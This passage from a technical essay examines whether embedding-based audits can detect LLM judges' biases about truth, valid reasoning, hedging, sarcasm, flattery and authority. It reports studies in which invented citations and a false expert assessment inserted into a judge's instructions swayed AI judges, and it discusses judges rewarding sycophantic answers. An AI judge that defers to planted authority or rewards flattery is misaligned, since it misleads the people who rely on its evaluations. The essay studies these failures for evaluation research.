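The cosine AUC of 0.365 means that false answers were usually closer to the question than truthful ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.635, so the embeddings contain something that separates the two groups. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that truthful and false answers look the same. The separation may arise because misconceptions tend to repeat the question's terms, while truthful answers have to correct them.

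Logistic regression separated them even better, at 0.731. It is a linear method applied to the embeddings, so this result appears to contradict the prediction. Marín argues that the classifier detects writing style, because the truthful answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than the false ones. The prediction depends heavily on this explanation, but he doesn't report a test of it, such as repeating the regression on answers matched for length and hedging.

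### Style as a stand-in for truth

Other work on TruthfulQA makes the explanation plausible. *Judging by the Cover*, an analysis of the benchmark's surface cues, also found that true answers are slightly longer and more hedged. In addition, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A predictor using only this cue would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06)/2 = 0.595. If the same shares hold in Marín's pairs, the cue alone would raise a classifier's AUC about two fifths of the way from chance to 0.731.

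Evidence from the multiple-choice version is less direct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* replies that a test-taker who sees all the options at once can use simple tricks, such as choosing the odd one out. A probe that scores one answer at a time can't use that trick, so TurnTrout's result shows that the benchmark contains shortcuts, but not that Marín's classifier used length and hedging.

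A probe that appears to detect truth may therefore be detecting how true answers are written in its training data. An auditor can check this by training a second classifier on style alone, using word count, the number of hedging words and whether the answer opens with "No". If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it detects truth. A stricter check uses new pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and more hedged. A probe that detects truth would still succeed on these pairs, while one that relies on style would score below 0.5.

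SAE features can mislead in the same way. Suppose a judge always picks the truthful answer, and truthful answers in the data usually contain more hedging. The audit will suggest that the judge favors responses that acknowledge uncertainty. The win-rate difference holds length constant, but this removes only part of the problem because answers of equal length can still differ in hedging. Training a model to satisfy this judge should make it more accurate, but a developer who relied on the audit might train the model to hedge more.

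### How judges treat wrong answers

Judges can usually reject a wrong answer that sounds confident, but invented citations mislead them much more often. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a language model had made the incorrect one more impressive. They built three sets of 500 pairs:

- In the citation set, the wrong answer refers to made-up studies and institutions, and the correct answer has no such additions.
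- In the confidence set, the wrong answer is assertive and the correct one is hesitant.
- In the formatting set, which uses maths problems, the wrong answer has equations and labelled steps, and the correct one is plain text.

The judges picked the correct answer in these shares of pairs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Invented citations | Confident tone | Polished formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
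| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs before the changes, so the judges may have made some of these errors because they didn't know the facts. Two other results suggest that the citations caused many of the errors. The confidence and citation sets both come from TruthfulQA, but all three judges did much better on the confidence set. A warning about false authority also raised the share of correct choices on the citation set from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. The warning did not supply the answers, so the judges must already have been able to reject many of the claims they had accepted.

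When Claude reviewed its own mistakes, it typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but it still described its original choice as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The older judges in Doddapaneni and colleagues' study sometimes did something similar.

The high scores for confident tone may be inflated. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so its questions and answers may be in the judges' training data. The original truthful answers also tend to be hedged, and the confidence set keeps this pattern. A judge that had learned to associate hedging with truth on these questions would score well without checking any facts.

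Formatting seems to sway judges most when the answers are equally good. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five judges strongly preferred markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Yet in Yin and colleagues' test, formatting rarely led a judge to accept a wrong solution to a maths problem. A judge can therefore strongly prefer a style and still judge facts well, at least when the error is easy to find.

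Legal writing contains errors that are harder to find. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a ruling. The examiners found citations of nonexistent provisions and said the longest ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also graded the work, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. This difference doesn't by itself show that fluent writing misled the grading model, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled pairs.

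### What an audit would report instead

The judge audit excluded prompts with a correct answer, so its data contains few pairs like these. Adding those prompts back would not reveal the problem and could produce a misleading result.

Suppose an auditor runs the method on Yin and colleagues' citation pairs. The SAE should easily learn a unit for citing studies and institutions, because every pair differs in this way and in similar words. It probably won't learn one for being wrong, because each wrong answer is wrong about something different. The auditor then calculates how often the judge chose the response with the citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 21.2% of the time and the response without them 78.8% of the time, so the win-rate difference is about −58 percentage points (ignoring the adjustment for length). For Gemma 4, the shares are 49% and 51%, a difference of −2 points.

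Every answer with citations is also incorrect, so the audit can't separate the effect of citations from the effect of errors. Claude's preference for correct answers therefore appears in these numbers as a strong dislike of citations. Gemma appears indifferent to citations because their pull roughly cancels out its preference for correct answers. The experiment with the warning suggests that citations attract both judges, since both made better choices once they knew to discount false authority.

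The same uncertainty affects conversations that the audit did cover. On Reddit's legal questions, Wedgwood and colleagues found that gpt-5.1 favoured detailed, context-specific advice over simply telling the user to contact the police. Its win-rate difference was about 16 points higher than that of Reddit users, although the human labels may have been reversed, which makes this comparison doubtful. Preferring detail is reasonable if the details are right, but if they are wrong, the judge is rewarding answers that a layperson would find hard to check.

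A response's relevance to the question doesn't show which of these is happening. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's relevance and its correctness. Across models, the correlation was −0.46, and some of the models with the most relevant answers were among the least correct. A feature such as "answers the question directly" may therefore be almost no help in determining whether the judge is choosing accurate legal advice.

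To separate the two effects, an auditor needs correct and incorrect responses to questions with known answers, each written with and without citations. Suppose a judge picks the correct response 98% of the time when neither has citations, and 79% of the time when only the incorrect one does. The 19-point drop measures how much the citations mislead the judge. This test needs no embeddings, but the auditor has to suspect that citations affect the judge before running it.

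## Testing for valid reasoning

Reasoning is valid if anyone who accepts the steps must also accept the conclusion. Validity doesn't depend on whether each statement is true or whether the final answer is correct, so a response can contain only true statements and still be badly reasoned. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because the same cancellation in 36/64 gives 3/4 instead of 9/16.

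*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a language model to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers to maths problems. The flaws include guessing, skipped steps, logical and arithmetic errors, and misused theorems. Legal reasoning can also reach the right conclusion in a flawed way, and *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has separate categories for right conclusions based on false premises and those based on incomplete premises.

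### A contrast pair for validity

To test whether an embedding encodes validity, we need two derivations that differ in nothing else:

- Every trainee is a member. Every member is a volunteer. So every trainee is a volunteer.
- Every trainee is a member. Every volunteer is a member. So every trainee is a volunteer.

Both versions use the same words and reach the same conclusion, but only the first is valid. In the second, the trainees and the volunteers could be two separate groups of members. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the people involved, so the pair doesn't test factual knowledge.

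The swap that breaks this argument makes another one valid. The other argument starts with "Every trainee is a volunteer" and concludes "So every trainee is a member". It is valid if the middle step is "Every volunteer is a member" and invalid if it is "Every member is a volunteer". If an encoder only added up one vector per sentence, going from the invalid to the valid version would move the embedding in opposite directions for the two arguments. Any linear probe would then have an AUC of 0.5 on the four texts, as with the capitals of France and Spain. For a probe to do better, the encoder would have to relate the steps to each other and record whether they fit together.

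Nobody seems to have published this test for general-purpose encoders. The nearest evidence comes from physics answers, statements about categories, and encoders built on reasoning models.

### Statements about a Carnot engine

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, used statements about a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that turns heat into work. The fraction of heat it converts is 1 − *T*<sub>C</sub>/*T*<sub>H</sub>, where *T*<sub>C</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. They expressed this correctly in five different ways and wrote three flawed copies of each, with nearly the same wording. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin shows how much the flaws matter:

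| Version | Fraction of heat turned into work |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − 300/500 = 0.40 |
| Temperatures in Celsius | 1 − 27/227 = 0.88 |
| Ratio upside down | 1 − 500/300 = −0.67 |
| Waste heat mistaken for work | 300/500 = 0.60 |

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer embedded all 20 statements with text-embedding-3-large. Each correct statement was close to its own three flawed copies, most clearly after the researchers subtracted the average vector to remove what all the statements have in common. If the embeddings reflected the physics, the five correct statements would form one group, or the statements with the same flaw would. The researchers compare the embeddings to novices, who tend to sort physics problems by surface features.

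The result comes from a plot of 20 statements, most of which state a formula without deriving it, so the test concerns correctness more than validity. We would also expect the vectors to group by wording even if they did encode the flaws, because each copy shares almost all its words with the original. In an audit, subtracting one response's embedding from the other's would cancel the shared wording. The five differences for the Celsius flaw might then point in a similar direction, since all five copies mention Celsius. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer don't report these differences. Their plot shows that a flaw changes the embedding less than rewording does, but the embedding could still encode the flaw.

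### Marked exam solutions

The main part of the study used 992 handwritten solutions from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4 transcribed each one in five ways, from a literal copy to a structured description. It was told not to correct or grade anything. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer then embedded the transcriptions with nine models, six of them versions of the same encoder, and checked whether solutions with similar embeddings had received similar marks.

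Similarity of embeddings was only weakly related to similarity of marks. The highest rank correlation was 0.198, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it came from representing the structured descriptions with the averaged internal vectors of a language model specialised in maths. The best result for text-embedding-3-large was 0.180, and no model exceeded 0.142 on the literal transcripts.

Groups of similar solutions also had mixed marks. The best grouping put 73% of solutions into groups of at least five, and the marks within a group typically spanned about seven points. Even these figures are optimistic, because Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer used the marks to choose the number of groups.

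Marks are a crude measure of reasoning, though. One student may lose three points for a wrong assumption and another for leaving the last part blank. Their solutions should have different embeddings, but this comparison treats the difference as a failure of the encoder. The study also didn't train a probe on the marks, so we don't know how well a classifier could have predicted them from the same vectors.

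*MathNet* (2026) tests text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in the judge audit, on a related task: finding a mathematically equivalent version of a problem. The encoder ranked the equivalent problem first in only 1.7% of cases, although it placed it in the top ten in 45.3%. *MathNet* attributes this to shared keywords such as "triangle", which can bring an unrelated problem to the top. Recognising that two problems are equivalent requires some grasp of their structure, but it doesn't require checking a proof.

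### Statements that break an ontology's rules

An ontology is a formal list of categories and the relations between them, such as the rule that every online gaming account is an online account. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, tested whether embeddings separate statements that follow such rules from statements that break them. They had a language model write 171,007 triplets based on 163 ontologies. Each triplet contains a true statement, a paraphrase of it, and a false statement in similar words, such as "an online gaming account is a kind of agent".

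An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the true statement closer to the paraphrase than to the false statement, so guessing would give 50%. The last column covers only the triplets in which the false statement has almost the same wording as the true one:

| Encoder | All test triplets | Nearly identical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.6% | 56.4% |
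| MPNet-base | 63.6% | 42.7% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 44.2% | 20.1% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 38.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 21.7% | 13.5% |

The best result of 73.9% and the drop to 13.5% accuracy on the hard cases, both reported in the paper's abstract, come from different encoders. The best encoder's lead may also be inflated because a Qwen model wrote the triplets.

Scores far below 50% suggest that wording affects the cosine more than meaning does, as in the usual negation test, but the vectors may still encode the difference in meaning. A high score wouldn't show that an encoder follows the ontology's rules, because the encoder could pass by registering that "agent" and "online account" mean different things, without recognising which statement is true.

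Babaei Giglou and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure inference. They suggest a separate test of whether a model can infer that every A is a C from the statements that every A is a B and every B is a C. The valid argument about trainees has this form.

They also retrained some encoders on the triplets. MPNet-base's score rose from 63.6% to as much as 98.9% on ontologies it hadn't seen in training. But in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, the same retrained encoder placed a category's correct parent among its first ten results 16.6% of the time, down from 18.3% before retraining. Babaei Giglou and colleagues suspect that it had learned to spot how the false statements were typically made. A probe for validity could also succeed by recognising the edits the researchers used to break the arguments.

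### Encoders built on reasoning models

Many recent encoders start from a large language model, called the backbone. Developers can train this model to reason better by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An encoder built on a backbone trained this way might represent arguments better.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, tested this on four pairs of backbones. In each pair, one model had received additional training of this kind and the other had not. They turned both into encoders with identical contrastive training and compared their benchmark scores:

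| Benchmark | Change with the reasoning-trained backbone, in points |
|---|---|
| MTEB (retrieval, clustering and similarity in many languages) | −0.19 to +0.06 |
| MTEB for code | −0.26 to +0.67 |
| BRIGHT (searches where recognising a relevant text takes reasoning) | −0.06 to +0.45 |

Chan and colleagues call this a null effect. Most of the differences are larger than the variation between training runs, but all are small. In a fifth pair, one backbone had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, and the encoder built on it scored 12 points lower on MTEB.

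Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes the route a model takes through its internal representations when it writes an answer. It leaves the overall arrangement of those representations almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning rearranges them. They add that contrastive training then pulls the two models together, which happened within the first 200 of 781 training steps in the pair they followed most closely. A linear probe trained to recognise news topics from one encoder's vectors also worked well on the other's.

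Contrastive training didn't remove every difference between the two models. Chan and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each token's vector in both models. The average overlap was 0.48 before contrastive training and 0.47 after it, which means the lists shared roughly six neighbours out of ten. The remaining differences could include information about validity. The benchmarks couldn't reveal this, since they measure retrieval and similarity, and a flawed proof can be as relevant to a search as a sound one. The study gives no reason to expect better search results from a reasoning-trained backbone, but it leaves open whether such an encoder represents broken steps better.

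### What a direct test would need

A direct test would be to train linear and non-linear probes on valid and broken versions of many derivations, with the same conclusion and length in each pair. Some wording swaps should repair one argument and break another, so that no single phrase reveals which version is valid. Researchers should also test the probes on types of error that weren't in the training data, because of what happened to the retrained ontology encoders. They would then need to repeat the test on responses of several hundred words, where one step is a much smaller part of the text.

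Some researchers already treat embeddings as a poor guide to reasoning. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) uses them only as secondary evidence that rewritten maths solutions keep their meaning, because embeddings can mix reasoning with shared words and formatting. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) criticises methods for comparing arguments on similar grounds and proposes representations designed to capture only logical content. Neither paper measures how much an off-the-shelf embedding encodes about validity.

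### How judges treat flawed reasoning

Language-model judges read the whole response, so they can notice a broken step, but they can also fill in a missing step themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes two solutions to a logic puzzle. Both conclude that something is "controlled" because it is "operational" and has "dispensers". That conclusion requires a rule connecting the three properties, which the first solution cites but the second leaves out. A formal verifier, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic, rejected the second solution, but the language-model judges accepted it.

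*LogicGraph* calls this a systematic bias, but one example doesn't show how common it is. The omission is also fairly mild, since the missing rule was part of the puzzle and a human marker might have overlooked it too. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) provides broader but less direct evidence. It documents olympiad maths solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty process, and cites earlier findings that judges tend to overlook logical fallacies. A judge that relies on the final answer would reward such solutions.

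*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that the automatic grader for the Polish legal exam overvalued length and conventional style, and sometimes scored fatally flawed answers close to a pass. The human examiners complained that the answers lacked legal logic. But the answers also contained invented provisions, so we can't attribute the grader's mistakes to flaws in the answers' reasoning alone.

The preference for length is better documented. *Judging the Judges* gave judges 50 pairs of a response and an expanded version with no new facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the expanded version by 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24. The same judges nearly always preferred a complete response to a truncated one, so they could detect real differences in quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a harmless string of padding to responses. Its measure of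 bias towards the padded version was 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared solutions that followed the same plan to test whether longer reasoning is better, which might justify rewarding length. Elaborating or restating a point never distinguished successful solutions from unsuccessful ones. Checking the result did distinguish them for some models, most clearly DeepSeek's.

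### What an audit could detect

An audit can detect a preference for length. In questions from askacademia, Wedgwood and colleagues found that many features represented wordiness and formality, and that gpt-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers. Counting words would reveal the preference for length without any embedding. Win-rate differences hold length constant, so an auditor should also report γ, the regression's coefficient for length.

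The audit probably can't detect a preference about broken reasoning steps, even if the auditor adds back the prompts that call for a proof or calculation. Like factual errors, broken steps are likely to change the embedding too little, and in too many different ways, for a 32-unit SAE to learn a unit for them.

A preference for valid reasoning could also appear as a preference for certain phrases, just as a preference for truth could appear as a preference for hedging. If valid solutions more often include a line such as "Let me check this by substituting the value back in", the audit might show only that the judge favors responses with a checking step.

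## Testing for fine style and pragmatic cues

Embeddings preserve a good deal of writing style. The audits described earlier found features for headings and bold type, emoji, slang, jokes, formality and refusals. These are all *coarse style*, which affects many words in a response or uses a few standard phrases, as refusals do. *Fine style* depends on one or two words, such as "perhaps", or on small habits of grammar and punctuation. *Pragmatic cues* are meanings that a reader infers from the wording and the situation together, such as sarcasm or flattery.

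### Separating style from topic

An encoder can seem to recognise style when it is recognising topic, because style varies with topic. *Does It Capture STEL?* (Wegmann and Nguyen, 2021) controls for this with pairs of sentences that have the same content in two styles. One pair serves as a reference, for example an informal sentence followed by a formal one. The task is to use the encoder's vectors to put a second pair in the same order. The styles differ in formality, complexity, contractions or the replacement of letters with numbers.

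Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, extended this idea to a benchmark with 96 datasets and tested 40 ways of representing text. Three of its tests are especially relevant here:

- The ordering test has a harder version with a distractor, a text on the same topic as the reference texts but in an unrelated style. An encoder that matches by topic will choose the distractor.
- The authorship test asks whether two passages have the same author, and at its hardest level the topic gives no clue.
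- In the probing test, a linear classifier reads simple linguistic features from the vectors. Each feature has five equally common levels, so guessing would give 20%.

| Encoder | Trained for | Ordering with a distractor | Authorship without topic clues (AUC) | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | style | 44.2% | 0.62 | 57.9% |
| CISR | style | 32.3% | 0.66 | 52.5% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | general use | 5.1% | 0.44 | 45.6% |
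| E5-large-v2 | general use | 5.2% | 0.48 | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | general use | 24.1% | 0.48 | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | predicting hidden words | 10.3% | 0.50 | 61.3% |

With two reference texts and three candidates, random ordering would succeed one time in six. Scores of about 5% therefore suggest that the general encoders matched the distractor by its topic. Qwen3-Embedding-8B seems to do better, but GPT-2 XL, an old language model not trained as an encoder, scored 29.1%. A vector that depends less on topic will match the distractor less often, even if it encodes little about style.

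StyleDistance's lead is also partly due to its training data. *StyleDistance* (2024) trained the model on synthetic texts with the same content in different styles, and this training included two of the eleven datasets in the ordering test. Without those two datasets, the model's lead over CISR shrinks to about 2 percentage points.

The probing results are much closer together. E5-base-v2, another general encoder, reached 52.1%, almost the same as CISR. General encoders therefore contain a lot of information about simple linguistic features, although these features have little effect on cosine similarity. But the encoders may have lost some of this information in training, because RoBERTa-base did better than all of them and a table of word and phrase frequencies reached 55.7%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that contrastive training caused any loss.

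An audit has an advantage over these similarity tests because subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes much of the topic they share. If formal responses differ from informal ones in a consistent direction, that direction can account for much of the remaining difference. This may be why audits detect formality easily while general encoders do badly on tests with a distractor. *STEB* doesn't include text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in the judge audit, so we can't say how much fine style it encodes.

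### How a long response dilutes a short cue

Many encoders represent a text as the average of its token vectors. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, and a stylistic cue shifts the vector of each token it affects by the same amount in the same direction. Formatting that affects 100 tokens moves the average by a quarter of that amount, while a two-token hedge moves it by 1/200 of that amount. The square of the distance the average moves determines how much an SAE gains by learning a unit for the cue, and it is 2,500 times smaller for the hedge.

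Real encoders can reduce this effect because each token's vector depends on the surrounding text. An opening such as "I'm not sure, but" could influence the vectors of the whole answer. But contrastive training puts little pressure on an encoder to spread that influence, since a hedged answer and a confident one match the same question equally well.

How often a cue appears also matters. If every sentence in a response contains a hedge, hedging becomes part of the response's coarse style, and an SAE is more likely to learn a unit for it. The same word can therefore be a fine cue in one response and a coarse one in another, depending on how much of the response it affects.

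### Hedging and degree of certainty

A contrast pair for certainty is "This drug lowers blood pressure" and "This drug may lower blood pressure". The second sentence makes a weaker claim but still supports broadly the same conclusion.

Cosine similarity doesn't follow this scale well. In an example from Truong and colleagues, "Global warming is real" was closer to a flat denial that called global warming a hoax than to "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real", which only expresses doubt. The cosine with the doubtful sentence was only 0.72. That sentence also adds more new words, which probably explains some of the difference.

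Truong and colleagues ran a broader test on altered statements from medical papers. They scored each pair of original and altered statements −1 for a negation, 0 for a claim of no evidence, and 1 for an added word such as "might" or "certainly". The rank correlation between these scores and the encoder's cosines was 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a poor result, but because "might" and "certainly" get the same score, the test mostly measures whether the encoder separates doubt from denial and can't show whether the vectors distinguish a weak claim from a strong one. Frias found that weakening "must" to "should" was harder to detect than negation, which is more direct evidence that the vectors distinguish weak and strong claims poorly.

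Counting hedging words wouldn't solve the problem either. Truong and colleagues cite the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of uncertainty but contains no hedging words.

Audits can still detect certainty when it affects the whole response. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found a feature for expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly, with a win-rate difference of −14 points among human raters. On Reddit, a feature for giving a definitive, unqualified answer had a difference of +8 points. The first feature mixes uncertainty with evasion, but a response can answer directly while admitting doubt. An auditor could therefore conclude that raters dislike uncertainty when they dislike evasion. A single "may" in a long response would probably not affect either feature.

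### Sarcasm and implied meaning

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning*, tested 14 encoders on seven datasets about meanings that a text doesn't state outright. One of the encoders was text-embedding-3-small. They compared the encoders with a table of word counts, which has no information about word order or context. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

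| Task | Guessing | Word counts | text-embedding-3-small | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling direct from indirect replies | 48.0 | 81.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Picking the meaning a reply implies | 24.9 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Inference from implied meaning | 62.9 | 86.0 | 78.1 | 96.2 |
| Understanding sarcasm | 51.0 | 12.5 | 35.5 | 69.0 |

The encoder in the judge audit almost always recognised that a reply was indirect, but identified the implied meaning only about half the time. Sun and colleagues think encoders do well when an implied meaning tends to go with particular words or phrases, and badly when it depends on context. The third task supports this, since word counts alone did better than text-embedding-3-small on it.

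The sarcasm result needs a different explanation. A classifier with no information about sarcasm should get about half the cases right, but one using word counts got only 12.5%. The test may contain near-copies of the training texts with the opposite label, which would make a classifier that relies on shared wording wrong most of the time. If so, the 35.5% for text-embedding-3-small means that its vectors encode wording more strongly than sarcasm, though they may still encode some information about sarcasm. Three encoders built on large language models scored 63% to 69%, so a single vector can contain at least some useful information about sarcasm.

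A probe for sarcasm can also learn the wrong markers. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for pragmatic reasoning, describes earlier work on Reddit comments that their writers had tagged as sarcastic with "/s". Models trained on these comments learned markers that differ substantially from how people express sarcasm without labeling it.

The cue is often in the context rather than the response. "What a brilliant plan" is praise if the user wants to keep two backups and sarcasm if the user wants to delete both. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) has a similar example for implied meaning. Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show was, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." She says so little that we infer the performance was dull. If the question had been "What did Alex do?", the same reply would imply nothing about the quality of the performance.

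An audit that embeds only the responses gives Betsy's reply the same vector in both cases, so it will miss a judge's preference about the implied meaning. Sun and colleagues embedded the question and its associated text together when they tested whether embeddings could pick the implied meaning, so their 56% is an optimistic estimate for such an audit.

### Politeness and flattery

Suppose two responses correct a user's reading of a contract. One says "You have misread this clause", and the other says "I think this clause may mean something slightly different". The second is more polite, more hedged and less direct, so a feature that separates the two could be described in any of these three ways.

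*CEI* summarises a theory by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson of why these properties go together. People speak indirectly to avoid embarrassing or imposing on others, and more so when the message is more threatening or the power difference is greater. The right amount of politeness therefore depends on who is speaking to whom, which the response alone may not reveal.

Direct measurements of politeness in general-purpose embeddings are hard to find. The closest evidence from an audit is a feature in PRISM for a neutral, formal tone that avoids inflammatory or partisan language, which human raters favoured by 9 points. This suggests that an audit can separate civil responses from hostile ones, but it doesn't show whether one can tell a tactful correction from a blunt one when both are formal.

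Explicit praise, such as starting an answer with "What an insightful question!", is the easier form of flattery to detect. Many responses use similar phrases, so their embedding differences could share a direction, and an SAE might learn a unit for them if they are common enough. But the praise is only a few words of a long response, so it may have little effect on the embedding.

Flattery is hard to detect when it consists of telling users that they are right. "The landlord is at fault" flatters a tenant and contradicts a landlord, but it has the same wording and the same embedding in both cases. Suppose a judge always prefers the response that sides with the user, and half the users are tenants and half are landlords. Responses that blame the landlord would win with tenants and lose with landlords. As in the negation example, these effects would cancel out, so a unit for blaming landlords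 would have a win-rate difference of zero.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the missing step is relating the two texts to each other. A classifier using text-embedding-3-small embeddings identified whether a post supported or opposed a politician with 80.0% accuracy. But judging whether two texts agreed by the similarity of their embeddings was only 56.7% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on both embeddings might do better.

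An audit could also detect a proxy for flattery rather than flattery itself. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment had a 12-point preference for responses that frame things optimistically and omit criticism. Flattering responses probably do this, but so do cheerful travel recommendations.

### How judges treat uncertainty

Judges can penalise an honest admission of doubt even when they know that the answer is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers to factual questions. A language model added either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", without changing whether the answer was correct. The judges received a reference answer and had to mark each response as correct or incorrect. They accepted these shares of 844 correct answers from GPT-4:

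| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Human raters did the same task on 100 questions and were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on the original answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. GPT-4o's drop is surprisingly large, since the judge only had to compare the response with the reference answer. The drop also varied a lot, and was 6.6 points on correct answers from another chatbot.

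The task mattered too, but not in the same way for every judge. When the judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, hedging the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 5 points but Llama-3-70B's by 16.5. In another test, Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither could be correct. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses reduced how often Llama-3-70B chose them from 58.6% to 22.8%.

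Newer judges may be less sensitive. Yin and colleagues paired assertive wrong answers with hesitant correct ones, and their results (see the section on factual correctness) suggest that a confident tone seldom misleads recent judges. But every pair in that test included a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how these judges would choose between two acceptable responses, which is what most pairs in the judge audit contain. Neither study tested the three judges in the audit.

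An audit should show a bias against hedging if many responses hedge throughout or the responses are short. If a long response contains only one hedge, the audit will probably miss the bias or attribute it to something broader, such as evasiveness. Wedgwood and colleagues found that all three judges favoured responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that focus on flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", while people leaned the other way. This preference is weak evidence about how the judges treat hedged claims, because embracing uncertainty is an attitude to life that a response can recommend very confidently.

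An audit will also miss the effects of hedging when both responses are hedged. When the researchers added hedges to both responses, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict in 22.1% of pairs. About half of these changes were from right to wrong and the rest from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely changed. If the hedges shift both embeddings similarly, the shifts cancel when one embedding is subtracted from the other, and the features contain no sign of what changed the verdicts.

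### How judges treat claims of authority

Yin and colleagues' tests showed that invented citations can mislead recent judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which fake references had already swayed both language-model and human judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including deference to authority, and found that even strong judges such as Claude-3.7-Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

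An audit can detect citations fairly easily because they repeat the same kind of wording, such as the names of journals and universities. But real and invented citations can look alike, so the audit would show only a preference for citing sources. Suppose one judge picks the response with citations 70% of the time, whether or not they are real. Another picks it 90% of the time when they are real and 50% of the time when they are invented. If half the citations are real, both judges pick the cited response 70% of the time overall and get the same win-rate difference. The audit therefore can't show that the second judge pays attention to whether the source exists.

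Claims of authority can also come from outside the responses. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can inspect a computer system before giving a verdict. In one example, an AI agent had to move a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the judge's instructions included a false assessment from a supposed expert, it made the same check but deferred to the expert, lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the work. An audit would miss this, as it would any cause outside the response text. The auditor would have to remove the cue and run the judge again.

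### How judges treat the style of their own model family

Wedgwood and colleagues found that gpt-5.1 favours responses from OpenAI models, which is consistent with other work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises judges' preference for their own model family as typically 10% to 25%, depending on the model, task and prompt. These figures show that the preference exists, but not that style causes it, because the judge might instead share its family's opinions, factual errors or rules about refusals.

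The model's name can also affect how a judge behaves. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists a bias called compassion fade, in which judges respond differently when they see a well-known model's name instead of an anonymous label. Auditors can't detect this bias from the responses, but hiding the names removes it.

If style is the cause, the result depends on whether that style is coarse. An audit could easily detect that a family uses more headings or longer paragraphs, although controlling for length would remove part of the effect. Subtler habits would be harder to detect. When Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well embeddings separate AI-written text from human writing, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 6.3 out of 100, compared with 30.1 for StyleDistance. Telling one company's models from another's could be harder still, because chatbots tend to write more like each other than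 like people. A probe trained for the purpose might find differences that these scores don't reveal.

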